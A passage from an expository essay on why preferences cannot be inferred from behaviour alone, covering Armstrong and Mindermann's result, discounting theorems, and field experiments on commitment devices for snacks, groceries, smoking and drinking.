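All four accounts produce the same behaviour, so they predict it equally well. Caplan's gun test can't help us choose between them, because what the man would do at gunpoint is part of his policy and every account already includes it.

A reward function can fit the man's behaviour without having anything to do with smoking. Suppose the reward function gives 1 for wearing a hat and 0 for anything else, and is paired with a planner that produces his actual behaviour whatever reward function it receives. This pair fits everything he does. The same planner can be paired with any other reward function, so every reward function fits. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

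The problem also appears in the Bayesian calculation. To find how probable the man's behaviour is under a given reward function, the observer has to add up over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

This requires $P(p)$, how plausible each planner is before the observer sees any behaviour. Standard IRL avoids estimating this by giving all the probability to the noisily rational planner.

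### How badly an assistant could do

Suppose an assistant has to act for this man and makes no assumptions about his planner. Its *regret* is the difference between the reward he could have had from the best possible policy and the reward he gets from the assistant's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on regret that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a similar problem. For any policy $\pi$ the assistant might follow,

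$$\max_{R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

In other words, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

For example, suppose the assistant can either fetch the man's cigarettes or hide them, and that rewards run from −1 to 1. If it fetches them when he values fetching at −1 and hiding at 1, its regret is 2, the largest possible. Hiding them is equally bad if his rewards are reversed. If the assistant decides by tossing a coin, he gets 0 on average in either case when he could have had 1, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. Even after watching him smoke for ten years, the assistant couldn't guarantee him a better result than the coin toss.

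The bound describes the worst case but does not give its probability. An assistant with good reason to think he wanted to quit could sensibly ignore the bound, but that reason would have to include something besides his behaviour.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often face a similar difficulty, since many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. The theory that a smoker's only desire is to wear hats seems contrived, so a preference for simplicity might rule it out.

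Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A typical prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in that program.

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with the fact that any explanation of the man already contains his behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for his behaviour. But some of the silly explanations in the table are hardly longer than that program, because "ignore rewards and do this" and "want exactly this" each add very little code. They call such explanations degenerate.

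An explanation that people would find reasonable probably needs more code than a degenerate one. Suppose the shortest program for the man's behaviour has a million bits, a degenerate explanation adds 50, and an explanation with cravings and a wish to quit adds 1,000. The prior makes the degenerate explanation $2^{950}$ times as probable as the reasonable one. More observation can't reduce this factor, since both explanations predict the same behaviour.

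Even if the observer can exclude the degenerate explanations, any reasonable explanation has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. The opposite reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses, which makes the program barely longer. So the explanation that a man values his health but gives in to cravings is about as simple as the explanation that he values ruining his health, usually acts against that wish, and fulfils it only when he has a craving.

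Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible and that reversing the signs adds little complexity. They only conjecture that reasonable explanations are longer, but they have some evidence for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, though the digits were irrelevant, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a shopper's behaviour would have to include the exact size of every such bias.

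People also disagree about what counts as a bias. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the reasonable explanation of why someone smokes depends on who gives it, that explanation must contain information that isn't in the smoker's behaviour.

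### How much the simplicity argument proves

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stood for the reasonable explanation of the smoker and every other explanation took millions of characters. A simplicity prior based on that language would favour the reasonable explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and restrict their results to languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, as ordinary programming languages can. You would already need to know the right explanation to invent a language that favoured it.

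The result about reversed signs is also only approximate. Two explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ by ten bits, which would make one about a thousand times as probable as the other. But there is no obvious reason why the shorter one should be correct, since a program that minimises penalties is as short as one that maximises rewards.

A better objection is that the shortest program for someone's behaviour probably refers to their goals. The shortest program for a chess player's moves probably includes the aim of winning and a method for looking ahead, rather than a list of moves, so a search for short programs would find the player's goal. The same may be true of the smoker. But a degenerate explanation can use that program as its planner and set the reward function to zero. The smoker's goals would then be inside the planner, and a preference for short programs gives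 the observer no reason to move them into the reward function.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Limiting the length of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help either, since a degenerate explanation can put nearly all of its complexity in the other one. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude the degenerate explanations in the table, but others could replace them. For example, a new explanation could treat the man as a perfect maximiser in half of all situations and as acting from fixed habit in the other half.

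In practice, nobody infers preferences by searching through all possible programs, and no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Evans and colleagues, for instance, consider only a few planners, such as naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The theorems don't imply that methods like theirs will fail. But if these methods succeed, it is partly because the researchers chose sensible planners, which they couldn't have done from the observed behaviour alone.

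### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that one can't work out what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They point out that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorems apply to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

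Caplan and Alexander could agree about everything a drinker does and everything he would do in other circumstances, including what he says at AA meetings, since speech is also behaviour. They would still disagree about whether he means it when he says he wants to stop, and a longer record of his drinking wouldn't tell us who was right.

Some of these assumptions seem to be ordinary claims about psychology, although the word "normative" suggests that they are all value judgements. Whether a smoker enjoys his tenth cigarette of the day is a question of fact, and evidence from his brain might help answer it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility with an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

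Alice might want to win Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his manner, that he is probably ahead. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%.

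But this only works if we know what the parts of the program represent, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. If Alice were human, we would probably watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that watching her would work in practice, but only because we already make many assumptions about other people.

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion less formally in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. Using this table to work out what the person wants is the "easy" version of the problem, and he argued that we still don't know how to solve it. A perfect model of someone reproduces their mistakes. To make better choices for them than they would make, a machine also needs a model of which parts of their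 behaviour are mistakes.

For many everyday purposes, it seems an assistant can be useful without a full theory of human error. It could make a rough guess that a smoker wants to quit, ask him about it, and avoid doing anything drastic. But to interpret his answer, the assistant would still need an assumption about when people answer sincerely.

### When the observer knows exactly how someone discounts

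Suppose the observer correctly models the dieter as a naive hyperbolic discounter with a $k$ of 1, has the right noise level for her choices, and has observed millions of her lunch choices at the counter. Skalse and Abate prove in their 2025 paper that this still isn't enough to work out which policy would be best for her under exponential discounting.

The dieter might have a colleague who gets no pleasure from eating a donut but then feels wonderful all afternoon. Both women discount the future in the same way and get the same rewards from the vegetarian meal.

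| | Dieter | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Donut: reward when eaten, then a step later | 10, then −8 | 0, then 12 |
| Meal: reward when eaten, then a step later | 2, then 6 | 2, then 6 |
| Donut's value at the counter | 10 − 8/2 = 6 | 0 + 12/2 = 6 |
| Meal's value at the counter | 2 + 6/2 = 5 | 2 + 6/2 = 5 |
| Donut's total without discounting | 2 | 12 |
| Meal's total without discounting | 8 | 8 |

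At the counter, both women value the donut at 6 and the meal at 5, so each takes the donut on 73% of days. Without discounting, the best policy is the meal for the dieter and the donut for her colleague. The observer could not tell which woman it was watching from her choices at the counter, however many lunches it saw.

Skalse and Abate's proof constructs such pairs by making changes to the rewards that cancel out, as in their result about mistaken discount rates. Let $d(t)$ be the weight someone gives to a reward $t$ steps away. Adding $x$ to the reward for entering a state and subtracting $x/d(1)$ from the reward for leaving it a step later does not change their behaviour. The dieter's $d(1)$ is 1/2, so subtracting 10 from the donut's immediate reward and adding 20 to its delayed reward turns her rewards into her colleague's.

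For an assistant with an exponential discount factor $\gamma$, the same changes leave a remainder of $x - \gamma x/d(1)$. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under $\gamma$, unless

$$\frac{d(1)}{d(0)} = \gamma.$$

This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, provided that the environment ends after a limited number of steps and the agent's actions affect which states it reaches before then.

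The ratio $d(1)/d(0)$ is the share of a reward's value that remains when the reward is delayed by one step. For a hyperbolic discounter it is $1/(1+k)$, or 1/2 for the dieter. An assistant with a $\gamma$ of 1/2 would trade off the present against the next step exactly as she does, so anything that cancels for her would cancel for the assistant too. But it would also value the donut at 6 and the meal at 5, and conclude that she was right to take the donut. The exception therefore doesn't help an assistant meant to correct for her impatience.

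Even an assistant with a $\gamma$ of 1/2 can go wrong over longer delays. The dieter gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/3, whereas the assistant gives it 1/4. A pleasure of 1 now and a harm of 3 two steps later therefore cancel for her but not for the assistant, which counts the harm as only 0.75. A related theorem shows that if two ways of discounting differ at any delay that can occur, this kind of ambiguity matters in some environment.

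Rewards are ambiguous in the same way for exponential discounters, but the ambiguity causes fewer problems. An assistant that plans with the person's own discount factor will find the same best policy whichever of the reward functions that fit her behaviour it has inferred. If she discounts hyperbolically, an assistant that copies her discounting will have a ranking of options that can change as time passes. To keep the ranking stable, it has to weigh rewards differently from the way she does.

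The undiscounted totals matter even to someone who discounts. Skalse and Abate prove that if one policy is better than another without discounting, a hyperbolic discounter will also prefer it when she considers the two from far enough in advance. So the dieter's undiscounted totals give the same ranking that she would give if someone asked her early enough.

The theorems' main weakness as a guide to practice is that they place no limits on what people might want. They allow for people like the colleague, whom most people would regard as very unusual. Suppose the observer knows what the meal is worth to the dieter and assumes only that a donut never improves her afternoon. The donut is worth 6 to her at the counter, so its undiscounted total can be at most 6, which is less than the meal's 8. The meal is therefore better for her, but this conclusion depends on an assumption that her choices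 at the counter could not have confirmed.

### Watching someone in more than one environment

Skalse and Abate's theorems also concern a single environment. People who behave identically in one environment may behave differently in another, as the dieter and her colleague do if they order one step early, from their desks. The dieter then values the donut at 2.33 and the meal at 3, so she prefers the meal. Her colleague values the donut at 0/2 + 12/3 = 4, so she still prefers the donut.

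Here the extra observations can recover the rewards exactly. Let $u$ be the donut's immediate reward minus the meal's, and let $v$ be the same difference for the delayed rewards. From how often the dieter chooses the donut in each place, the observer learns that

$$u + \frac{v}{2} = 1 \quad\text{at the counter,}\qquad \frac{u}{2} + \frac{v}{3} = -\frac{2}{3} \quad\text{at her desk.}$$

The only solution is $u = 8$ and $v = -14$, which gives the correct undiscounted gap of −6. The inferred gap isn't very sensitive to $k$ in this case. An observer who thought $k$ was 0.5 would get −7, and one who thought it was 2 would get −6.5.

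When people discount exponentially, observing them in different environments can help identify their rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments an observer should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain.

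They tested their method on simulated experts in small, randomly generated decision problems. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the learner's loss, meaning how far it fell short of the expert, in the hardest of 1,000 new environments. The loss was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment and 0.03 when the learner chose among ten very different ones. Taking the ten environments in turn did almost as well, so in this test the variety mattered much more than the choice. Choosing carefully helped more when some of the ten were similar.

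Another test used mazes with rewards at certain goals, and the method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. These mazes were informative because the expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares. Similarly, an observer might learn something about a smoker from a week in which he can't get cigarettes.

Villin and colleagues also prove that some errors remain however many demonstrations the observer collects. If the best choice in a new environment depends on an aspect of the reward function that behaviour in the observed environments doesn't reveal, more observation of those environments can't help. An observer who has only seen a smoker near a shop that sells cigarettes may be unable to say what would be best for the smoker elsewhere, even after watching for another thousand days.

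These results assume that the observer knows how the person chooses. Villin and colleagues assume that experts are noisily rational, with a known amount of noise. If an expert is less rational than this, the guarantees hold with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. That error could be large for someone who lapses often.

The two equations for the dieter also rely on the assumptions that ordering a donut is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself, and that a donut is worth the same to her wherever she orders it. Without these assumptions, both sets of choices could also come from a perfectly consistent woman who liked donuts better when she bought them at the counter. More environments don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either, because the policy in their theorems already covers every situation. Once the observer has settled on a planner, seeing choices in more environments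 can reveal a great deal about rewards, but it can't establish that the planner is right.

### The same limits in economics

Economists who study sequences of decisions know a version of this problem, which Rawat and Rust trace to work in the 1990s and early 2000s, including papers by Rust in 1994 and by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Suppose someone can either smoke or abstain in each of three situations. His behaviour gives an observer three numbers, the probability of smoking in each situation, but he has six rewards, one for each action in each situation. Even an observer who knows his discount factor, and how likely each action is to lead to each situation, has to get three of the rewards from somewhere else.

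The usual solution is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is known, often that it is zero. The choice probabilities then determine the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the person's behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards and make wrong predictions about new circumstances.

A perfect fit proves little, because anyone can get one by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If a person smokes 80% of the time in some situation, smoking there gets a reward of $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ and abstaining gets $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$. With these rewards, every future situation has a value of exactly zero, so the person has no reason to look ahead, and the choice formula returns the original probabilities. This resembles the degenerate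 case of a smoker who wants exactly what he does. The method fits any behaviour because the rewards only restate the probabilities of the actions on a logarithmic scale.

For someone who struggles with temptation, even a natural choice of zero can mislead. A woman might smoke on 40% of evenings at home and 80% of evenings at the pub. With a noise parameter of 1 and no later consequences, her log odds of smoking equal the value of smoking minus the value of abstaining, which is −0.4 at home and 1.4 at the pub. If abstaining is worth zero in both places, a cigarette is worth −0.4 to her at home and 1.4 at the pub, so a smoking ban in pubs would make her worse off. But she would behave the same way if a cigarette were worth −0.4 to her everywhere and the effort of resisting one made abstaining at the pub worth −1.8. If that effort disappears when nobody can smoke, the ban would make her better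 off.

Economists sometimes have good independent grounds for assuming what the rewards are. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given that assumption, the researchers could use the players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. The assumption is reasonable because the rules of tennis define winning, but there is no comparable basis for assuming what a smoker is trying to achieve.

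According to Rawat and Rust, economists have found that some predictions about new policies are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Conclusions about whether a policy makes people better off can depend more on which of those reward functions is chosen.

In 2021, Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack studied a person who has to complete a task before a deadline, where the net benefit of doing it varies randomly from day to day. They found that if she hasn't done the task already, she becomes more likely to do it as the deadline approaches, whether or not she is present-biased. A patient person also waits, hoping for an easier day, and becomes less choosy as the remaining days run out.

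Heidhues and Strack proved that any pattern of this kind is compatible with any degree of present bias, including none, for a suitable distribution of benefits. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, Alice's delay was informative because the observer knew her paper took the same effort every day. An observer who didn't know this could watch thousands of people like Alice meet their deadlines without learning whether any of them had procrastinated. To find out, the observer would need further assumptions about the benefits or a different kind of data, such as how much each person would pay for the chance to put the task off.

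## What advance choices, commitments and cues reveal about food, tobacco and alcohol

A log of what someone eats, smokes or drinks contains only the choices they made at the last moment. Researchers have also collected evidence on what people choose a week ahead, what they expect to do, what they will give up to restrict themselves, and which surroundings bring on a craving. Interpreting this evidence still requires assumptions about how people choose, but it can rule out explanations that a consumption log of any length leaves open.

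### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, which included banks, a hospital and several shops. The participants, who did not know they were in an experiment, each chose either fruit (an apple or a banana) or a less healthy snack (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts) to receive at a stated time the following week. When the time came, the researchers returned, claimed to have no record of the first choice, and asked what the person wanted now.

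Some people chose just after lunch, when most would be full, and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. This gave four groups of 50.

| At the first choice | When the snack arrived | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack | Of the rest, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
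| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

About half of the 200 people asked for fruit in advance, and roughly 70 of them changed their minds. Only about five people switched to fruit.

Random error can't explain this. Suppose someone's tastes are the same in both weeks and she picks fruit with probability $p$ each time. The chance that she picks fruit and then chocolate is $p(1-p)$, the same as the chance that she picks chocolate and then fruit. If random error were the only reason for switching, the 75 or so people who switched should have split about evenly between the two directions.

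An observer who used the noisily rational choice formula would therefore infer different preferences from each week's data. Suppose the observer treats the group who were full both times as one typical person and sets the noise parameter to 1. From the advance choices, the observer would infer that fruit has about 1.05 more utility than the unhealthy snacks, but from the choices made when the snack arrived, that the unhealthy snacks have about 0.85 more utility than fruit.

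Real hunger is a better explanation for some of the switching. Someone who orders an apple after lunch and takes a chocolate bar at five o'clock may simply be hungrier than she expected. But people also switched when they made both choices at the same time of day, when they could have predicted their hunger from how they felt as they ordered. The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day, so this argument applies to people on average, not to every individual. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they demand self-control only from their future selves.

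### Groceries at the door

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) ran a larger test with groceries, reported in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*. They signed up 389 customers of two shops in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles for free home deliveries, again without telling them about the experiment. Each customer filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 foods priced at about a dollar each. Half the foods were fruit and vegetables, and the rest were sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person arrived with the basket and some extra foods from the same list, and offered to swap up to four items.

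Of the 389 customers, 46% made at least one swap on a delivery when they had no chance to rule out swaps in advance. Customers made swaps on 203 of these deliveries. In 91 of them, the balance of fruit and vegetables to sweets and snacks stayed the same, so passing whims may explain much of the swapping. But the balance shifted towards sweets and snacks in 96 of the other 112.

Customers might also have switched because of new information, such as finding on the day that the peaches they had ordered looked bruised. In Chicago, all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the sweets and snacks were. For the Los Angeles experiment, the researchers chose mostly perishable sweets and snacks, such as bread from the shop's bakery, and included some canned and packaged produce. Customers there still swapped fruit and vegetables for sweets.

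The average effect was small. Between order and delivery, a basket lost about a fifth of one fruit or vegetable item and gained about 60 calories, on a total of roughly 3,000. Each item in a basket was much less likely to change than a snack in Amsterdam, perhaps because the office workers had to choose again, while the grocery customers were shown their existing order and had to ask for a swap. A snack to eat now is probably also more tempting than one for the cupboard. The measured conflict between someone's earlier and later choices depends on how soon before eating they make the later one.

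In the following weeks, Sadoff and colleagues asked customers whether they wanted the option to swap again or would rather stick to what they had ordered. Giving up the option is a simple commitment device, and 53% of customers took it at least once. Customers who had swapped before were less likely to commit (44%) than those who had never swapped (60%), and the pattern was the same in both cities. Offering the commitment had no detectable effect on what customers ended up with, largely because those who committed mostly had little to resist.

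Sadoff and colleagues suggest that the people with the largest self-control problems are the least aware of them, like the naive agents in theories of present bias. But their data don't rule out that some customers were glad they swapped carrots for crisps and kept the option to swap because they hoped to do it again. An observer would need to know how customers felt about the swap afterwards to tell this group from the naive one.

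### What smokers expect of themselves

An observer can also ask people what they want. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank's staff approached 2,000 smokers in the street in 2006 and 2007. A control group of 616 got only leaflets about the dangers of smoking and how to quit. Before getting the leaflets, 75% of this group said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, and 48% had tried to in the previous year.

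If these answers were sincere, most of the smokers were unlike the contented glutton, who has no wish to change. But a smoker can want to stop eventually and still want to smoke today, and only 18% said they wanted to stop now. An assistant that hid the cigarettes of everyone who wanted to quit eventually would act against the current plans of most of them.

The smokers also overestimated their chances of quitting. In the control group, 55% said they would quit within six months. The bank's staff came back after six months with a urine test for recent nicotine use. In the largest of the study's three waves, 13% of the control-group smokers who took the test passed it, or 9% counting everyone who wasn't tested as still smoking.

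A smoker who can forecast his own behaviour accurately will sometimes be wrong by chance, but a large group of such smokers shouldn't be wrong by more than 40 percentage points in the same direction. The forecasts therefore count against any explanation in which smokers know what they are going to do, including rational addiction and fully sophisticated present bias. This evidence is limited, because telling a stranger with a leaflet that you'll quit soon is easy and polite. This is Caplan's cheap talk objection, and one way to answer it is to have smokers stake money on what they say.

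### Staking money on quitting

The bank offered 781 of the smokers a contract. A smoker who signed opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar, and could add money but not withdraw any for six months. If he then passed the urine test, he got his money back without interest. If he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

Someone whose preferences never change has no reason to sign such a contract to help him quit. He can quit without risking his money if he wants to, and if he doesn't want to, he'll lose the money. Of the smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. By the end, their accounts held an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of their monthly income, or what they would normally have spent on cigarettes in six months.

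Caplan predicted that few people would buy contracts like this, and he could fairly take the result as support, since only 11% signed although roughly three-quarters said they wanted to stop some day. But refusing the contract doesn't show that someone wants to smoke. A naive smoker who expects to quit next month sees no need for it, however sincere he is, and a sophisticated smoker who expects to fail even with money at stake should refuse it too. Signing is more informative, and the smokers who signed had also given different answers beforehand. For example, 29% of them had said they wanted to stop now, compared with 16% of those who refused.

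Of the 83 people who signed, 54 failed the test at six months. Most of them had stopped making deposits early, and they lost 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had saved about 1,080. Before signing, 74% had said that they would quit within six months, but about half as many did. So people who pay for a commitment can still be wrong about their own future behaviour.

The test at 12 months was a better test of the contract because the bank had already returned or given away the money, and its staff tested everyone they could find at a day or two's notice. Smokers offered the contract, whether or not they signed, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which about 9 to 15% passed. The estimates vary with the assumptions made about smokers who weren't tested, and in the largest wave the staff could find only 64% of the smokers.

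That is a large improvement on a low success rate, though the estimate is imprecise. The lower figure amounts to about 27 extra non-smokers among the 781. But only 21 of the 83 people who signed passed the 12-month test, and some of those would have quit anyway. Either chance inflated the estimate or the offer also encouraged some people who turned it down, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise. (Karlan was also the president of a company that sells commitment contracts online, which the paper discloses.)

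### Paying to stay sober

In the Philippine contract, a smoker who was sure he would quit could expect to get his whole deposit back. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, designed a choice in which commitment cost money even for those who succeeded. In 2014, he recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who drank roughly three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks, they came to an office every evening except Sunday, took a breathalyser test and received a payment.

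Schilbach paid one group 90 rupees a visit, drunk or sober. Another group received 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if the test found no alcohol. A third group tried the second scheme for three days and then chose, for each of the next two weeks, between keeping it and taking a fixed payment. They made this choice for fixed payments of 90, 120 and 150 rupees.

The sobriety scheme pays 120 rupees for a sober visit and 60 rupees if the man has been drinking. Choosing it over a fixed 90 rupees is weak evidence of a self-control problem, because a man who expects to be sober on more than half his visits earns more from the scheme even if he doesn't want to change anything. The scheme can never pay more than a fixed 120 rupees, and it pays less whenever he drinks, but about half of the men chose it over that amount. About a third chose it over a fixed 150 rupees, giving up 30 rupees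 on each sober day and 90 on each day when they had been drinking, although they earned only around 300 rupees a day from their work.

Becker and Murphy's rational addict would never choose the scheme, since he already drinks as much as he thinks worthwhile, and a penalty for drinking can only make him worse off. Present bias, self-control costs and cue-triggered drinking could each give a drinker a reason to choose it, so we can't tell from the result which of these theories is right. The result does show that many of the men, when they made the choice, expected to drink later but preferred not to.

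The scheme raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But the men drank almost as much as before over the whole day, because they moved most of their drinking to after the visit, and Schilbach found no lasting reduction. Their choices therefore don't show that they wanted to give up alcohol. Some may have wanted only to stay sober until the evening and planned to drink after that.

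Schilbach also gave every man a savings box at the office and promised to add 10 or 20% to whatever was in it at the end of the study. Men offered payments for arriving sober saved over 50% more than men who received similar payments whether or not they were sober. Their earnings and spending on alcohol had hardly changed, so having more money to save doesn't seem to explain the difference. For half of the participants, chosen at random, the box stayed locked until the end of the study. Locking it raised savings only among men who weren't offered the sobriety payments.

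Schilbach takes this as evidence that alcohol makes people more short-sighted about money. If he is right, a model that fits a man's behaviour when he is sober may not fit it after he has been drinking. An observer who assumed a single discount rate would misread his saving as well as his drinking.

### Hunger, triggers and relapse

The theory that cues push people into using drugs predicts that their behavior will vary with their surroundings, and most smokers say it does. More than nine in ten of the Philippine smokers told the bank's staff that particular situations made them want to smoke. This alone doesn't show that the cue causes a mistake, because a cigarette may be more enjoyable after a meal, in which case someone who smokes then is getting what he wants.

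How people handle their triggers is better evidence. Well over half of the smokers said they tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke. Someone who was happy with each cigarette would have no reason to do that. Smokers who signed the contract were more likely to avoid such situations than those who declined (66% compared with 51%), although the difference shrinks once other characteristics are taken into account. An observer who recorded where people went could use this avoidance as evidence of a wish not to smoke.

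Giné and colleagues later interviewed three people who had signed the contract and got their money back. One of them had stayed off cigarettes for a year and then relapsed. She worked in a smoky go-go bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes. She resisted while her savings were at stake, but once the programme ended she was soon smoking about 20 a day. She told the interviewer that she tentatively planned to quit within a year, "but there are so many temptations". Her surroundings were the same before and after she relapsed, so the cues alone can't explain the change. Both the money and the cues seem to have mattered, which fits Loewenstein's hot states better than a hot mode in which incentives have no effect.

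Bernheim and Rangel recommended reminders of a drug's harm as a defence against cues. The Philippine study tested a similar idea by offering 603 smokers pocket-sized cards with pictures such as a blackened lung or a premature baby, and almost everyone accepted one. A year later, 40% remembered the cards and knew where theirs was, and 6% were using it to help avoid smoking. The cards had no significant effect on quitting. This is weak evidence against reminders in general, since most people had stopped looking at theirs.

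A passing state such as hunger can affect plans as well as actions. In Amsterdam, people ordered a snack to be delivered the following week. Those who would be hungry when it arrived chose fruit 44% of the time if they were full when they ordered, but only 22% of the time if they were hungry. For those who would be full when it arrived, the figures were 74% and 56%. People partly accounted for how hungry they would be the following week, but they also let their present appetite influence the choice, even though it was irrelevant.

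Read and van Leeuwen describe a similar experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues that involved curiosity instead of hunger. People chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried it. The people who chose early had apparently failed to predict how curious the quiz would make them.

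A person choosing in advance can therefore misjudge what they will want later. A man who orders an apple for five o'clock just after a large lunch may have forgotten what being hungry is like. If he takes a chocolate bar instead when the time comes, he could be correcting a bad forecast. An assistant that held him to the apple because he chose it calmly would be acting on what he wanted when he was full.

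### Why people accept or refuse a restriction

For several reasons, people's demand for commitment is a poor measure of how much they want to control themselves.

Naive people don't ask to be restricted, as the theories predict. The grocery customers who swapped most were the least likely to give up the option to swap, and Giné and colleagues caution that their results don't apply to smokers who wrongly believe they will quit without help. People may also refuse because their circumstances could change. A sophisticated dieter might keep the option to swap in case her sister, who hates salad, comes to stay. An assistant that helped only the people who asked to be restricted would miss many of those who lapse most.

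Demand for commitment also depends on how the researcher asks. In Chicago, the delivery person phoned customers a few days before the delivery and asked whether to bring extra items, and 33% declined. Some may have said no to save the caller trouble, or without realising that they were giving something up. In Los Angeles, the question made clear that customers could keep the option or stick to their order, and that neither was any trouble, and 78% chose to commit at least once. Sadoff and colleagues also changed the timing, asking Los Angeles customers just after they ordered, and the two groups differed in other ways. But with a gap this wide, it would be unwise to read either percentage as the share of people who know they have a problem.

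The rickshaw drivers, too, may have wanted to please. They saw the study's staff every evening and blew into a breathalyser in front of them, so they could have chosen the sobriety scheme to look responsible. Choosing it also cost them less than it appears, because Schilbach put only one of each man's three answers into effect, and nine times out of ten it was the one about 90 rupees. The men knew that any of their answers might count, but not how likely each was. Confusion is a less convincing explanation, because they had already tried the scheme, and in any week fewer than 7% gave contradictory answers.

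Even someone who understands a contract perfectly may sign it for an unrelated reason. One of the three interviewees in the Philippines signed up because his wife had cancer and he wanted a safe place to save for her medicine. He did stop smoking, but his signature was weaker evidence of a wish to quit than it seemed. Sign-ups also depended on the collectors who came to the door each week for deposits. About 12% of smokers signed when the offer included these visits and 4% when it did not. The visits were convenient, and some people may have found it easier to quit knowing that a collector would come and notice the smell of smoke.

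Charging for a commitment removes some of these motives, because few people will give up much money to be polite, but it usually removes most of the demand too. In an experiment Schilbach describes on how people spread out unpleasant work, over half of the participants restricted their own future choices when it was free, and only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. The Chennai drivers were unusual in being willing to pay. They may also not resemble other drinkers, since they drank heavily every day and agreed to three weeks of breathalyser tests. Only 29% of the men the surveyors first approached reached the main stage of the study.

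### Deciding which choice should count

Suppose an observer sees a woman order fruit a week ahead, take chocolate when the time comes, avoid the bakery and pay to have the chocolate removed. Noise, a stable taste for chocolate and a contented habit no longer explain her behaviour. It seems natural to conclude that she really wants the fruit.

That conclusion needs another premise. The woman who orders the fruit and the woman who takes the chocolate are the same person at two times, and both choices are equally real. The payment shows that the earlier self expects a conflict and cares about winning it, but only that earlier self, who already wanted fruit, decides to pay. The woman with anorexia could sign a contract to lose money whenever she gained weight. She would be giving up money to hold herself to a plan, as the Chennai drivers did, but most people would want to help only the drivers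 keep to their plan.

Economists usually side with the earlier self, as Gruber and Köszegi did when they worked out the best cigarette tax. Sadoff and colleagues call this "simply tradition" and try three ways of judging their customers' swaps. They use a version of the noisily rational choice formula to estimate how much customers value features of food, such as being a fruit or vegetable, first from the advance orders and then from the baskets customers kept at the door. A typical customer who swapped lost about 5% of her basket's value by the first set of estimates and gained about as much by the second.

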